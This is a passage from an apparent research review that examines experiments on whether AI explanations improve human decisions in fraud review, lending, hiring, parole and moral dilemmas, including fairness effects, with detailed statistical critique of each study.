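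Managers rated the screens with explanations slightly higher on qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness. The average rating rose from 3.10 to 3.31 with important features, from 2.81 to 3.10 with counterfactuals, and from 2.85 to 3.11 with ranking criteria. Managers who reported knowing little about AI showed no statistically significant increase.

Kalff and Simbeck tested managers' understanding with five statements, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills." Managers could answer yes, no or "you can't tell", so someone who guessed at random would get about 1.7 right on average. The table gives the average number of correct answers before and after the explanation, with an asterisk where the change was statistically significant.

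| Explanation | Low AI literacy | Medium AI literacy | High AI literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| Counterfactual | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

The only significant gain is also the largest change, but it started from the lowest score in the table, 1.98. The other two groups with high AI literacy scored 2.29 and 2.48 on the same plain screen, so the low start was probably partly chance, and some of the rise would have happened anyway. If the group had started at 2.4, the gain would have been about 1 point instead of 1.4, which is still large. The group also ended at 3.35, the highest score in the table.

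The fall from 2.93 to 2.36 among the least literate managers who saw counterfactuals is weaker evidence. With nine comparisons, one result like this could easily occur by chance. Scores fell in all three groups with the ranking criteria, which is harder to dismiss as chance. However, no group saw the plain screen twice, so tiredness could explain some of the falls.

The managers rated their own AI literacy, and those who rated themselves highest did worst on the plain screen, which Kalff and Simbeck interpret as overconfidence. A firm that wanted to give different explanations to different staff would therefore need to test their knowledge rather than rely on self-ratings. The managers also never chose whom to interview, so the experiment is evidence about understanding but not about decisions.

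### Professional fraud analysts

Amarasinghe and colleagues did test decisions, using past purchases from an online retailer. The retailer's model, a random forest, scores each purchase for fraud risk from 0 to 1,000. The system normally approves purchases below 500, rejects those above 617 and sends the rest to analysts. The researchers gave purchases that needed review to the only three professional analysts available, who could approve a purchase, reject it or pass it to a senior colleague.

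The trial had seven arms of 500 purchases each. In one, analysts saw only the purchase details, and in another they also saw the model's score. Three arms added a feature attribution from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter. The last two added fake explanations, which listed either randomly chosen features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

The researchers measured the revenue the retailer would lose through wrong decisions, as a share of what it could have earned. After consulting the analysts, they counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the purchase price. Blocking a genuine purchase cost 0.8 times the price, because the customer might pay another way and would probably come back. They assumed senior colleagues always decided correctly but took ten minutes.

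| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per purchase | Accuracy | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| … with SHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| … with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| … with LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| … with random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
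| … with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

The score saved analysts 28 seconds per purchase, mostly because they passed fewer cases to senior colleagues. Explanations used up some of that time without significantly reducing the revenue lost, and real explanations did no better than fake ones.

Analysts nevertheless felt more confident with the real explanations. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and of 36% when they also saw LIME explanations. They reported less confidence with the fake explanations than with the real ones, so they could apparently tell that something was wrong. This did not affect how well they decided.

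Accuracy would have been a misleading measure. Only 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, so an analyst who approved everything would have been 85% accurate, better than any arm of the trial. The LIME arm had the highest accuracy but also lost the most revenue. In an earlier study with the same analysts and retailer, Jesus and colleagues reported that explanations improved accuracy. That study used an artificial sample in which half the purchases were fraudulent, and it treated every mistake as equally costly.

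The trial was too small to show that explanations have no effect. Each arm contained only about 75 frauds, so the apparent fall in the share caught, from 49% to 38% with SHAP, is a difference of about eight frauds and could be due to chance. The analysts also saw the arms in a fixed order, with SHAP as the first explanation and the fake ones last, so they may have learned to ignore explanations as the trial went on. They got no feedback on their mistakes, which they would get at work and which might have taught them when an explanation was useful. They also saw mainly cases in which the model was unsure, where explaining its score may help least.

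### An interpretable model in a fashion company

An interpretable model may avoid unfaithful explanations, but people can still use it badly. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) compared how employees at a large multinational fashion company used an interpretable model and an uninterpretable one. They report this field experiment in a working paper, *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where Kellogg works, employees accepted the uninterpretable model's advice more often and had more difficulty questioning it.

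Rejecting more advice can be good when some of it is wrong. But the paper's title suggests that employees also performed worse with the interpretable model, which would mean that they rejected too much good advice. This complicates Rudin's argument that people can combine an interpretable model with what they know. A loan officer who can see the deduction for a missed payment can correct it using what he knows, but he can also dismiss it when it was justified. One company's experience does not establish which happens more often in lending.

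### Results across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* Every experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The researchers expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

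On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The first figure may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favoured studies in which AI helped people. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

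Two experiments used the same design for different tasks. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone, the AI was 73% accurate, and together they were 69% accurate. When people classified pictures of birds, they were 81% accurate alone, the AI was again 73% accurate, and together they were 90% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a loan officer who predicts default less well than the model may also be bad at knowing when to override it.

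Showing people an explanation made no significant difference to the results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work. That may go too far, because the experiments varied widely in their tasks, participants and models, and the analysis grouped all kinds of explanation together, so the average could hide a useful kind. The analysis does show that adding just any explanation is not a reliable way to improve decisions.

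The more recent review by Raees and Papangelis included only studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, though it did not combine their effect sizes. It lists feature-based and example-based explanations as having no effect. Methods that made people think harder did better, such as cognitive forcing, which interrupts people so that they engage with the problem. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so the review offers little evidence about experienced loan officers.

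### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation, and that this is why some explanations help and most do not. Their main example is a maze. If a model outputs only that the maze has a way out, a person has to trust the answer or solve the maze himself. If the output also shows the route, he can check in seconds that the route never crosses a wall.

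Being able to check makes even a poor model useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who is 80% accurate at a task, and a model that is right only 10% of the time but whose correct answers she can always recognise. She accepts those and solves the rest herself, so her accuracy becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82.

They list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies and ask whether people working with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone. In 21 tests, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's recommendation, and the combination did not outperform both. In five, the explanation did let people verify it, and the combination outperformed both. These five involved solving mazes and answering questions, such as trivia questions where the explanation gave people evidence to check. In the remaining three, the combination outperformed both without a verifiable explanation, but it also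 did so when people saw only the recommendation and the model's confidence.

The pattern fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification. The five successes also came from tasks with definite answers, which may differ from predicting default in other ways. A better test would keep the task the same and change only how easily people can check the answer. Fok and Weld suggest one in which people find the nearest of three exits from a maze. They predict that showing the shortest route to one exit would not help, but showing the shortest routes to all three would.

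One of the 21 unsuccessful tests, from work by Green and Chen, involved lending. They found in an online experiment that people could not judge how accurate a risk assessment was and did not adjust their reliance to its performance. Even with a feature attribution, nobody can check today whether an applicant will default next year.

A loan officer can still check parts of the attribution. If it lists £40,000 of debt and the applicant's bank statements show £4,000, he has found an error. Fok and Weld's theory allows for such cases because it treats verification as a matter of degree. It also suggests that an attribution would be more useful if each figure were linked to its source document. The fraud analysts similarly said they wanted explanations they could easily check against the rest of the data.

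Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning matters less than whether it helps the person verify the answer. A correct route through a maze is useful even if the model found its answer some other way. But the reasons a lender gives an applicant do need to be faithful, because she needs to know what actually counted against her.

### Explanations for the people who build models

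Biecek and Samek (2024) object to treating user studies as the final test of every explanation method. In *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, they distinguish explanations that help users accept or challenge a decision from explanations that help developers find faults in a model. A developer may want a complicated explanation that loan officers will never see, so testing it on them would be pointless. They complain that reviewers' demands for user studies make it harder to publish methods meant for developers.

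The objection is right about methods for developers, but those methods still need testing. Biecek and Samek themselves say that a method is good if it provides a measurable benefit. Researchers could plant faults in several models and count how many each developer finds with and without the explanation. A lender whose developers use an explanation to find a coding error has benefited, even if its loan officers ignore every explanation they see. But if the lender claims that explanations help its loan officers, it needs evidence about those officers.

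### A trial that could answer the question

Amarasinghe and colleagues say that a convincing trial needs a real task, real data, real users and a design that isolates the effect of the explanation. For lending, this means giving experienced loan officers files like those they handle at work. The researchers would assign them at random to four arms, with equal numbers of decisions in each:

| Arm | What the comparison reveals |
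|---|---|
| No AI | How well officers decide alone |
| Recommendation only | Whether the advice helps |
| Recommendation and true explanation | Whether the explanation adds anything |
| Recommendation and plausible false explanation | Whether its truth matters |

Many studies lack the second arm. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite a trial in which five anaesthetists got better at predicting low blood oxygen when they had a model with SHAP explanations. Nobody tested them with the model alone, so the improvement may have had nothing to do with SHAP. The fourth arm uses false explanations that are plausible, which makes it a stricter test than the fraud trial, where analysts rated the fake explanations as poor. For example, a false explanation might name high debts when the model had relied on a missed payment. If officers do equally well with true and false explanations, the benefit comes from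 having something to read or from the extra time they spend on the file.

Researchers also need to know which recommendations are wrong. Repayment records don't show this reliably, because refused applicants have none and outcomes depend partly on chance. Researchers can instead plant errors in old files, for example by counting a debt twice in the data the model uses while leaving the correct figure in the applicant's documents. An officer who reads the documents can then catch the mistake, and no real applicant is affected. The planted errors should be about as common as real ones, since officers who find a mistake in every other file will become unusually suspicious.

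The trial would have to be large. Suppose officers override half of the wrong recommendations, and an explanation raises this to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,600

independent decisions. Decisions by the same officer are not independent, because some officers override more than others. If each officer makes 20 decisions and the correlation between them is 0.1, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 4,600 per arm. That is 230 officers per arm, or 920 in total.

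These figures count only decisions in which the recommendation is wrong. If the model errs in one file out of five, each officer has to handle 100 files to see 20 errors. The other 80 files show whether the explanation also leads the officer to reject good advice. An explanation that raised the override rate for wrong recommendations by five percentage points but lowered the acceptance rate for correct ones by two would gain one correct decision per 100 files and lose 1.6.

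Letting each officer work in several arms would reduce the sample needed, since researchers could compare the same officer's decisions across arms. But an officer who noticed a false explanation might distrust the true ones that followed. Lenders could instead pool their staff, or settle for detecting only large effects. Detecting a rise in correct overrides from 50% to 65% takes about 490 decisions per arm under the same assumptions, which a lender could collect with 25 officers in each arm.

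## Whether explanations help people correct unfair recommendations

A loan officer could use an explanation to notice that a model penalises women, and then override it. Experiments provide better evidence that explanations help people notice bias than that they help people correct it. Explanations help people notice bias when a model openly uses a protected feature, but people who see them may follow the biased recommendations more closely than people who don't. A recent paper concludes that explaining a model's bias makes decisions fairer, but its measure of fairness would probably have improved even if the explanations had had no effect.

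### Equal, correct and apparently fair decisions

Discrimination is the part of moral judgement that researchers can measure most easily. They can count how many men and women an officer approves, or show him the same file with the applicant's sex changed. Neither check requires knowing the right decision about any one applicant, which may depend on questions with no established answer, such as whether late wages excuse a missed payment. Under the four-fifths rule in American hiring guidelines, a success rate for one group below 80% of another's is evidence of discrimination. These checks cover only a small part of moral judgement, since an officer could treat men and women equally while ignoring everyone's circumstances.

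Equal decisions can also be wrong. Suppose that 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants would repay a loan.

| Loan officer | Men approved | Women approved | Women's rate ÷ men's | Correct decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts perfectly | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 200 |
| Also approves 20 women who would default | 60 | 60 | 1 | 180 |
| Tosses a coin | about 50 | about 50 | about 1 | about 100 |

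The perfect predictor fails the four-fifths rule, but the coin passes it. In an experiment, reporting only equality would make the coin look better, and reporting only accuracy would hide the difference in approval rates.

Whether people see a gap in accuracy between groups as fair can depend on what they think caused it. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about an imaginary system for detecting cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on the first race was 88% accurate and a model trained only on the second was 78% accurate. Participants rated three versions of a combined system: 88% accurate for both races, 83% for both, or 88% for one and 78% for the other. When they had no sign that the races differed, they preferred equal accuracy. When the separate models differed in accuracy, they often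 thought it fairer to preserve the difference. Ratings of fairness are therefore a poor substitute for counting decisions.

### Direct and proxy bias in loan predictions

A model has direct bias if it uses a protected feature such as sex, and proxy bias if a permitted input has the same effect. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that compared the two with 350 lay people in the United States. The researchers used about 14,000 loan records from the lending site Prosper. The records did not include sex, because American law forbids lenders to consider it, so the researchers invented one for each borrower so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time. In a second version, they replaced sex with a university, in some cases a women's college. They then trained a logistic regression on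 each version, knowing it would learn to favour men.

Each participant judged ten loan applicants, five of each sex. The model predicted that three of the men and two of the women would repay on time, so the women's rate was 0.67 of the men's. Participants saw the model's prediction and six facts about each applicant, including loan size, occupation, and either sex or university. For 206 participants, a bar chart also showed how far each fact had pushed the prediction towards repayment or lateness. The other 144 got no explanation. All participants then said whether they thought the applicant would repay on time, and the researchers counted a "yes" as an approval. After the tenth applicant, participants rated the system's fairness.

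The researchers then told everyone that the model had favoured men and had failed the four-fifths rule. In the proxy version, they also told 117 people which colleges were associated with women, and gave the rest a general warning that models can discriminate through proxies. After this disclosure, participants judged ten more applicants.

The table gives the estimated effects, with asterisks marking those that are statistically significant. Fairness ratings are on a five-point scale, and the approval ratio is women's approval rate divided by men's.

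| Change | Direct bias: fairness rating | Direct bias: approval ratio | Proxy bias: fairness rating | Proxy bias: approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation added, before any disclosure | −0.89* | −0.13* | +0.11 | −0.10* |
| Bias disclosed, no explanation | −0.29 | +0.09 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Bias and colleges disclosed, no explanation | – | – | −0.42* | +0.06 |
| Bias disclosed, with explanation | −0.01 | +0.09 | −0.43* | +0.10* |
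| Bias and colleges disclosed, with explanation | – | – | −0.66* | +0.16* |
| Explanation and fullest disclosure, compared with neither | −1.01* | +0.01 | −0.46* | +0.03 |

When the model used sex directly, the chart made people see it as much less fair. Yet they approved 13 fewer women in every 100 than people who had no chart, with no significant change for men. In the proxy version, people with the chart approved seven fewer women in every 100 and did not rate the model as any less fair. Participants' decisions were always more equal than the model's recommendations, so they did correct some of its bias, but they corrected less of it when they saw the chart.

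The participants' comments suggest how this happened. Without the chart, people relied on their own opinions of a college, and one wrote that they had never heard of it. With the chart, some people judged the college as the model did. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college." Goyal and colleagues think the explanations helped people rationalise the predictions rather than challenge them. Some people used the chart to correct the bias. In the direct version, those who mentioned sex when judging a woman usually predicted that she would repay or chose the neutral answer, but there were too few of them to offset the rest.

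The explanations also made people more accurate, by about four percentage points with direct bias and two with proxy bias. Women repaid less often in this invented data, so people could get more answers right by copying the model's bias. A lender that judged the explanations by accuracy would have considered them a success.

The accuracy result also exposes a weakness in the experiment. Participants answered a factual question about whether the applicant would repay, but the researchers treated the answer as a decision. Someone could believe the model's prediction that a woman was likely to pay late and still think it wrong to refuse her for that reason. The experiment is better evidence that explanations lead people to accept a model's predictions than that they make people more willing to discriminate.

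Wang, Liang and Yin found a similar result in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, a study in which people bid in a rental housing market with the help of an AI system. Participants' decisions differed more by race when the system was more biased, and when it came with explanations. According to Goyal and colleagues, the effect of the explanations persisted after participants lost access to the system. If so, removing a biased model would not immediately undo the harm, because its users would have learned from it.

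### Telling people that the model is biased

Disclosure helped most when the model's bias worked through a proxy, the applicant's college. Among people who could see the chart, learning about the bias and the colleges raised the approval ratio by 0.16. They could now recognize that the model had marked an applicant down for attending a college that admitted mainly women. One participant who had received only the general warning thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to tell from the charts whether the model was discriminating.

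However, the disclosure mostly offset harm the explanation had done. People given both the chart and the fullest disclosure approved women at about the same relative rate as people given neither. The estimated difference in the proxy version was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.10. A lender that only wanted more equal decisions would have gained little or nothing by adding both.

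Goyal and colleagues conclude that neither explanations nor disclosures are enough alone, but the evidence that disclosure needs an explanation is weaker than it looks. Full disclosure raised the ratio by a significant 0.16 with the chart and a non-significant 0.06 without it. The difference between those effects is 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.06, so it could easily be due to chance. For direct bias, the estimated effect of disclosure was 0.09 with or without the chart.

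Nobody judged the second ten applicants without a disclosure, so practice may account for some of the change. After the full disclosure, many participants who recognised the bias also chose a neutral answer, which may have been their way of refusing to endorse the prediction, but the researchers counted neutral answers as agreement with the model.

Before the experiment, participants also answered questions about how much they trusted AI in general. Those who trusted it more were less likely to notice the proxy bias and made less equal decisions until they had read the disclosure. Even after reading it, one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to."

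A lender has to measure the model's bias and identify the proxy before it can make such a disclosure, and by then it could usually change the model instead of asking each loan officer to compensate for the bias. Goyal and colleagues accept this, but note that a firm may be renting a model it cannot alter. In that case, the lender would do better to name the proxy inputs than to issue a general warning. Keeping the list on the screen would also help, since some participants could not remember which colleges were which.

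### Overrides that shift the errors

Explanations can also change who suffers from mistakes without reducing their number. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked 600 lay people to read 14 short online biographies and say whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Recruiters make similar judgements when they search the web for candidates. If the software labels a woman professor as a teacher, she may never hear about a vacancy for a professor.

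Participants saw a recommendation with each biography and earned £0.05 for each correct answer. One group got no explanation. For the other two groups, LIME highlighted the words that had most influenced the recommendation, with a different model for each group. One model used words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words that predict a person's gender, including "husband" and "wife" but also "dance" and "engineering". The researchers chose biographies for which both models gave the same answer, so all three groups saw identical recommendations.

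Six of the 14 recommendations were wrong, and all six followed stereotypes, labelling three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors. Six of the eight correct recommendations also fitted the stereotype.

Participants were 59.5% accurate with no explanation, 56.9% when shown job-related words and 58.0% when shown gendered words, and these differences were not significant. But the explanations changed who was mislabelled. Without an explanation, participants labelled 41% of the women professors as teachers, compared with 22% of the men professors, a gap of about 19 points. The gap shrank to 9.7 points among people who saw gendered words and widened among those who saw job-related words. Job-related words made people more likely to mistake teachers of either sex for professors, but the increase was larger for men.

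People who saw the gendered explanations could have narrowed the gap without recognising a single mistake, so the smaller gap alone does not show that the explanations worked. In the table below, three imaginary participants each treat the 12 recommendations that fit the stereotype differently, and all three follow the other two recommendations.

| What the participant does with the 12 | Correct answers out of 14 | Women professors called teachers | Men professors called teachers |
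|---|---|---|---|
| Follows all of them | 8 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| Tosses a coin each time | 8 on average | 1.5 of 4 on average | 1.5 of 3 on average |
| Overrides all of them | 8 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 3 |

All three get the same number right, because exactly half of the 12 recommendations are wrong. The first is biased against women professors and the third against men professors. Flipping a coin comes closest to treating women and men equally. The real participants who saw gendered words behaved a little more like the coin-flipper. They overrode more recommendations that fitted the stereotype, whether those were right or wrong, and they overrode significantly more correct recommendations than people without an explanation. This spread the errors more evenly, but it was not appropriate reliance.

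Spreading errors more evenly may still be worthwhile. If a recruiter is going to overlook some professors anyway, there is a good case that women should not make up most of those overlooked. But this way of correcting for bias works only if the model is biased in the direction people expect. The researchers left out errors that run against the stereotype, such as labelling a woman teacher as a professor, because they are less common. If a model made many such errors, overriding its stereotyped answers could make the errors less evenly spread.

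People rated the model that used gendered words 2.5 out of 5 for fairness, and the model that used job-related words 3.5, although both made the same recommendations. Participants who gave the lowest ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, and those who gave the highest overrode 31%. The ratings were unrelated to whether people overrode the right recommendations. A firm whose explanations showed only inputs that seemed relevant to the job would therefore probably get better ratings and fewer overrides from its staff, even if its recommendations were just as biased.

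Schoeffer and colleagues suggest telling people how a system's results differ between groups. A recruiter who knew that the model mislabelled women professors as teachers more often than it did men professors could recheck the women it had labelled teachers. The recruiter would still need evidence in the biographies to identify which of them were professors.

### A reported success with parole decisions

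Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a chart designed to help people correct unfair recommendations. It showed how much a model discriminated by race and which inputs contributed most. They asked 48 lay people in the United States, half of them Black and half white, to grant or deny parole to people whose criminal records came from the COMPAS data. The researchers copied each record across races and sexes, so that no group had a worse history than another. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with both a recommendation and the chart, in an order that varied between participants.

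For each participant, the researchers calculated the gap in accuracy between decisions about Black and white candidates, regardless of which was higher, and did the same for men and women. The gaps shrank from one condition to the next, and the researchers concluded that the charts had made people fairer.

The gaps would have shrunk anyway, because people made more decisions in each successive condition. Imagine someone with no bias at all who judges 60% of candidates correctly, whatever their race. With eight decisions, she sees four Black and four white candidates. She might easily get three right in one group and two in the other, which is a gap of 25 points. With 32 decisions, she sees 16 in each group, and her luck has more chance to even out. If p is her accuracy and n is the number of decisions per group, chance alone produces an average gap of about

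0.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n).

For p = 0.6 and groups of 4, 8 and 16, this gives 28, 20 and 14 points. The formula is an approximation, and the table uses exact values.

| | No AI | Recommendation | Recommendation and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average gap by sex, in points | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Average gap by race, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
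| Gap expected from chance alone, in points | 27 | 19 | 14 |

The observed gaps are no larger than those an unbiased person would produce by chance, and they fall at about the same rate. They are slightly below the chance figures, perhaps because the two groups contained the same mix of easy and hard cases, which the formula ignores. The results are therefore no evidence that the charts reduced bias. They also do not show that participants were unbiased, because this much noise could hide real biases.

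Daish and colleagues anticipated the objection. They say they ran a simulation with synthetic data before the experiment and found that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect. They do not report the simulation's assumptions or figures, and its conclusion is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. They could settle the matter by drawing a balanced set of eight decisions from the 32 each participant already made and recalculating the gaps.

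The other fairness measures have the same problem, some more severely. One is the difference between how often a participant denied parole to Black and to white candidates who did not reoffend. In the condition without AI, each participant saw only two such candidates of each race, so their difference could only be 0, 50 or 100 percentage points.

The researchers ignored the direction of each gap because some participants might favour Black candidates and others white ones, and an average that kept the direction could then be zero even though nearly everyone was biased. But keeping the direction also lets chance errors cancel out. The loan experiment avoids the problem of chance errors that don't cancel, because its approval ratio keeps the direction and participants judged ten applicants both before and after the disclosure.

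Daish and colleagues also report that the charts made denials of parole more accurate, although overall accuracy did not change. Among the people whom participants denied, the average share who had gone on to reoffend was 45% without AI, 53% with recommendations and 63% with charts. The 45% figure is suspicious because half of the candidates reoffended and participants were right 60% of the time, so reoffenders must have made up more than half of all denials. It probably reflects participants who made very few denials, whose individual percentages can be extreme. Very few denials are more likely among eight decisions than among 32.

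The experiment contained no unfair recommendations, so even a real improvement would not have shown that explanations help people correct them. The researchers simulated the recommendations to be right half the time for every group. They also generated the charts with random numbers, so a chart that indicated high bias had no connection to the recommendation beside it. This gave the researchers control over what participants saw, but they acknowledge that it limits how far the results apply to real systems. If the charts had helped, they would have done so by making people more careful about their own prejudices. That would be valuable, but a short reminder might do the same with less effort, and participants rated the system with charts as the hardest to use.

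### Loan officers and recruiters

The loan, biography and parole experiments all used lay people, and professionals could do better or worse. A recruiter may know which colleges admit only women, a loan officer may know which postcodes are mostly Black, and both may have had training in discrimination law. But professionals also handle many more cases than the participants, who judged between 14 and 56 each, so they have more time to pick up a model's biases. The professional fraud analysts in the earlier trial did no better with explanations than without them, but that trial did not measure fairness.

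People notice direct bias, which is the most encouraging result but the least useful to a lender. Where the law forbids lenders to consider an applicant's sex, a chart explaining the recommendation should have no bar for it. Any bias will usually come through proxies, and the explanations did not help people notice bias of that kind.

A lender could test its own officers with pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's sex, showing the two versions to different officers, with and without explanations. It would then compare the gap in approval rates between men and women when officers see explanations with the gap when they don't, using the same number of files in each condition. It should ask officers whether they would approve the loan, because predicting repayment is not the same as deciding to lend.

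Small effects would be hard to detect. Suppose officers approve women ten percentage points less often than men when they see only a recommendation, and an explanation halves the gap. If about half of applicants get loans, an 80% chance of detecting this five-point improvement requires roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (4 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 3,100

independent decisions for each combination of sex and condition, or about 12,500 altogether. Comparing the paired files directly would reduce the number.

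## Whether reasons given by a machine improve moral judgement

Besides treating men and women equally, a loan officer has to make moral judgements such as whether late wages excuse a missed payment. In experiments, advice from machines often changes people's moral judgements, but there is little evidence that it improves them. Results conflict on whether adding reasons to the advice makes any difference.

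### Explaining a score and justifying a refusal

"Your debt ratio added 9 points to your estimated risk" explains a loan applicant's score but does not justify refusing her. The lender might justify the refusal on the grounds that it would expect to lose money on the loan and that a debt she could not repay would leave her worse off. She could accept the explanation and still reject the justification, for example by arguing that the lender should offer her a smaller loan.

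Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that the right that matters to people affected by automated decisions, including loan decisions, is a right to a justification, not an explanation. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he thinks he has an infection and knows that the blood service will test for it. His reason explains the donation but does not justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting other people at risk.

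They also argue that understanding a system is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. Scientists do not fully understand how paracetamol works, but people trust it because they trust the clinical trials and the regulators. Conversely, if a simple and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating donor kidneys also reduced the chances of anyone who drove a red sports car, everyone could understand it but nobody would trust it.

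The sports car example is also a good argument for explanations, because someone has to understand the algorithm to discover the rule about cars. Checking the results by race or age might never reveal it. Babic and colleagues accept that understanding an algorithm can be a reason to distrust it. The paracetamol example fits predictions better than decisions, because repayments can test a prediction, as a trial tests a drug, but cannot show that refusing a loan is right. Babic and colleagues would agree, which is why they ask that a model be justifiable as well as reliable.

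Babic and colleagues model the review of decisions on the American appeal court. An appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and does not normally try to find out her real motives. This could let a biased decision through if the stated reasons were good enough. For example, such a review would probably have passed the language models in Karvonen and Marks's résumé experiment, whose reasons never mentioned race. Babic and colleagues would also examine how the decisions affect different groups, which could reveal such a bias.

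### How explanations help people object

A justification depends on the facts of the case, and a faithful explanation shows a loan applicant which facts affected the decision. If the lender says only that it refuses risky loans, she can dispute the policy but not how the lender applied it to her. If she learns that a missed payment added 7 points, she can ask for a correction because the record is wrong, or for an exception because her employer paid her late and the missed payment is therefore weak evidence about her. She can also argue for a different rule, on the grounds that one missed payment should never count for so much.

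An inaccurate explanation could lead a loan applicant to waste her appeal on a fact that had no effect on the decision. So even if the lender owes her a justification, it may need an accurate explanation to give her a justification she can contest.

Some of Babic and colleagues' arguments for requiring justifications also support explanations. Having to give a reason forces the lender to commit to a statement that others can criticise. It can also make the person deciding stop and think, and it treats the applicant as someone who deserves an answer. Babic and colleagues warn that a lender could equally use reasons to placate people and discourage complaints.

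Some researchers are sceptical about automating justifications, because the facts a model learns from cannot determine which ethical principle a lender should adopt. But a language model can easily write a paragraph of ethical reasoning, and people may find it persuasive whether or not the principle behind it is good.

### The Sberbank experiment

The clearest evidence that a machine's reasons can make people agree with it comes from the neuroscience laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) presented 165 people with 18 dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. In one dilemma, a firefighter can rescue five children only by breaking a window and knocking someone off the sill to his death.

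A control group answered without any outside influence. A second group first heard an "AI" answer each dilemma, and a third heard it answer and give one or two sentences of ethical reasoning, such as "From the perspective of harm minimization, option B preserves more lives." The "AI" was a set of recordings in a robotic voice, which a researcher played. A fourth group answered on a video call with six actors, who all gave the same answer. In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the researchers chose answers they expected participants to find wrong.

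Participants answered aloud and then privately on a form. The researchers measured conformity as the average distance between their answers and a set of reference answers, so a smaller distance meant more conformity.

| What participants heard | Average distance | Spoken answers that differed from private ones |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answers alone | 1.56 | 0.8% |
| AI's answers with reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
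| Answers from a human majority | 1.12 | 56% |

Adding reasons increased conformity by 0.80 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a large effect. The difference between the AI with reasons and the human majority was much smaller (d = 0.22) and not statistically significant.

In interviews, people who heard only answers tended to dismiss the AI. One called it "simply a soulless machine," and others thought it needed more training. People who also heard reasons were more likely to credit it with knowledge of ethics. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the reasons changed what people thought, whereas the human majority mostly changed what they said aloud. The private answers fit this interpretation. The researchers also suggest the change may last, but they did not question participants again later.

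Each group had only about 41 people, so the experiment does not establish that the AI's reasons were as influential as the human majority. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations, runs from about −0.1 to 0.3. At the upper end, the majority's advantage over the AI with reasons would be about as large as the effect of adding the reasons. The paper also doesn't specify whether the distances come from spoken or private answers, which matters a great deal for the human group.

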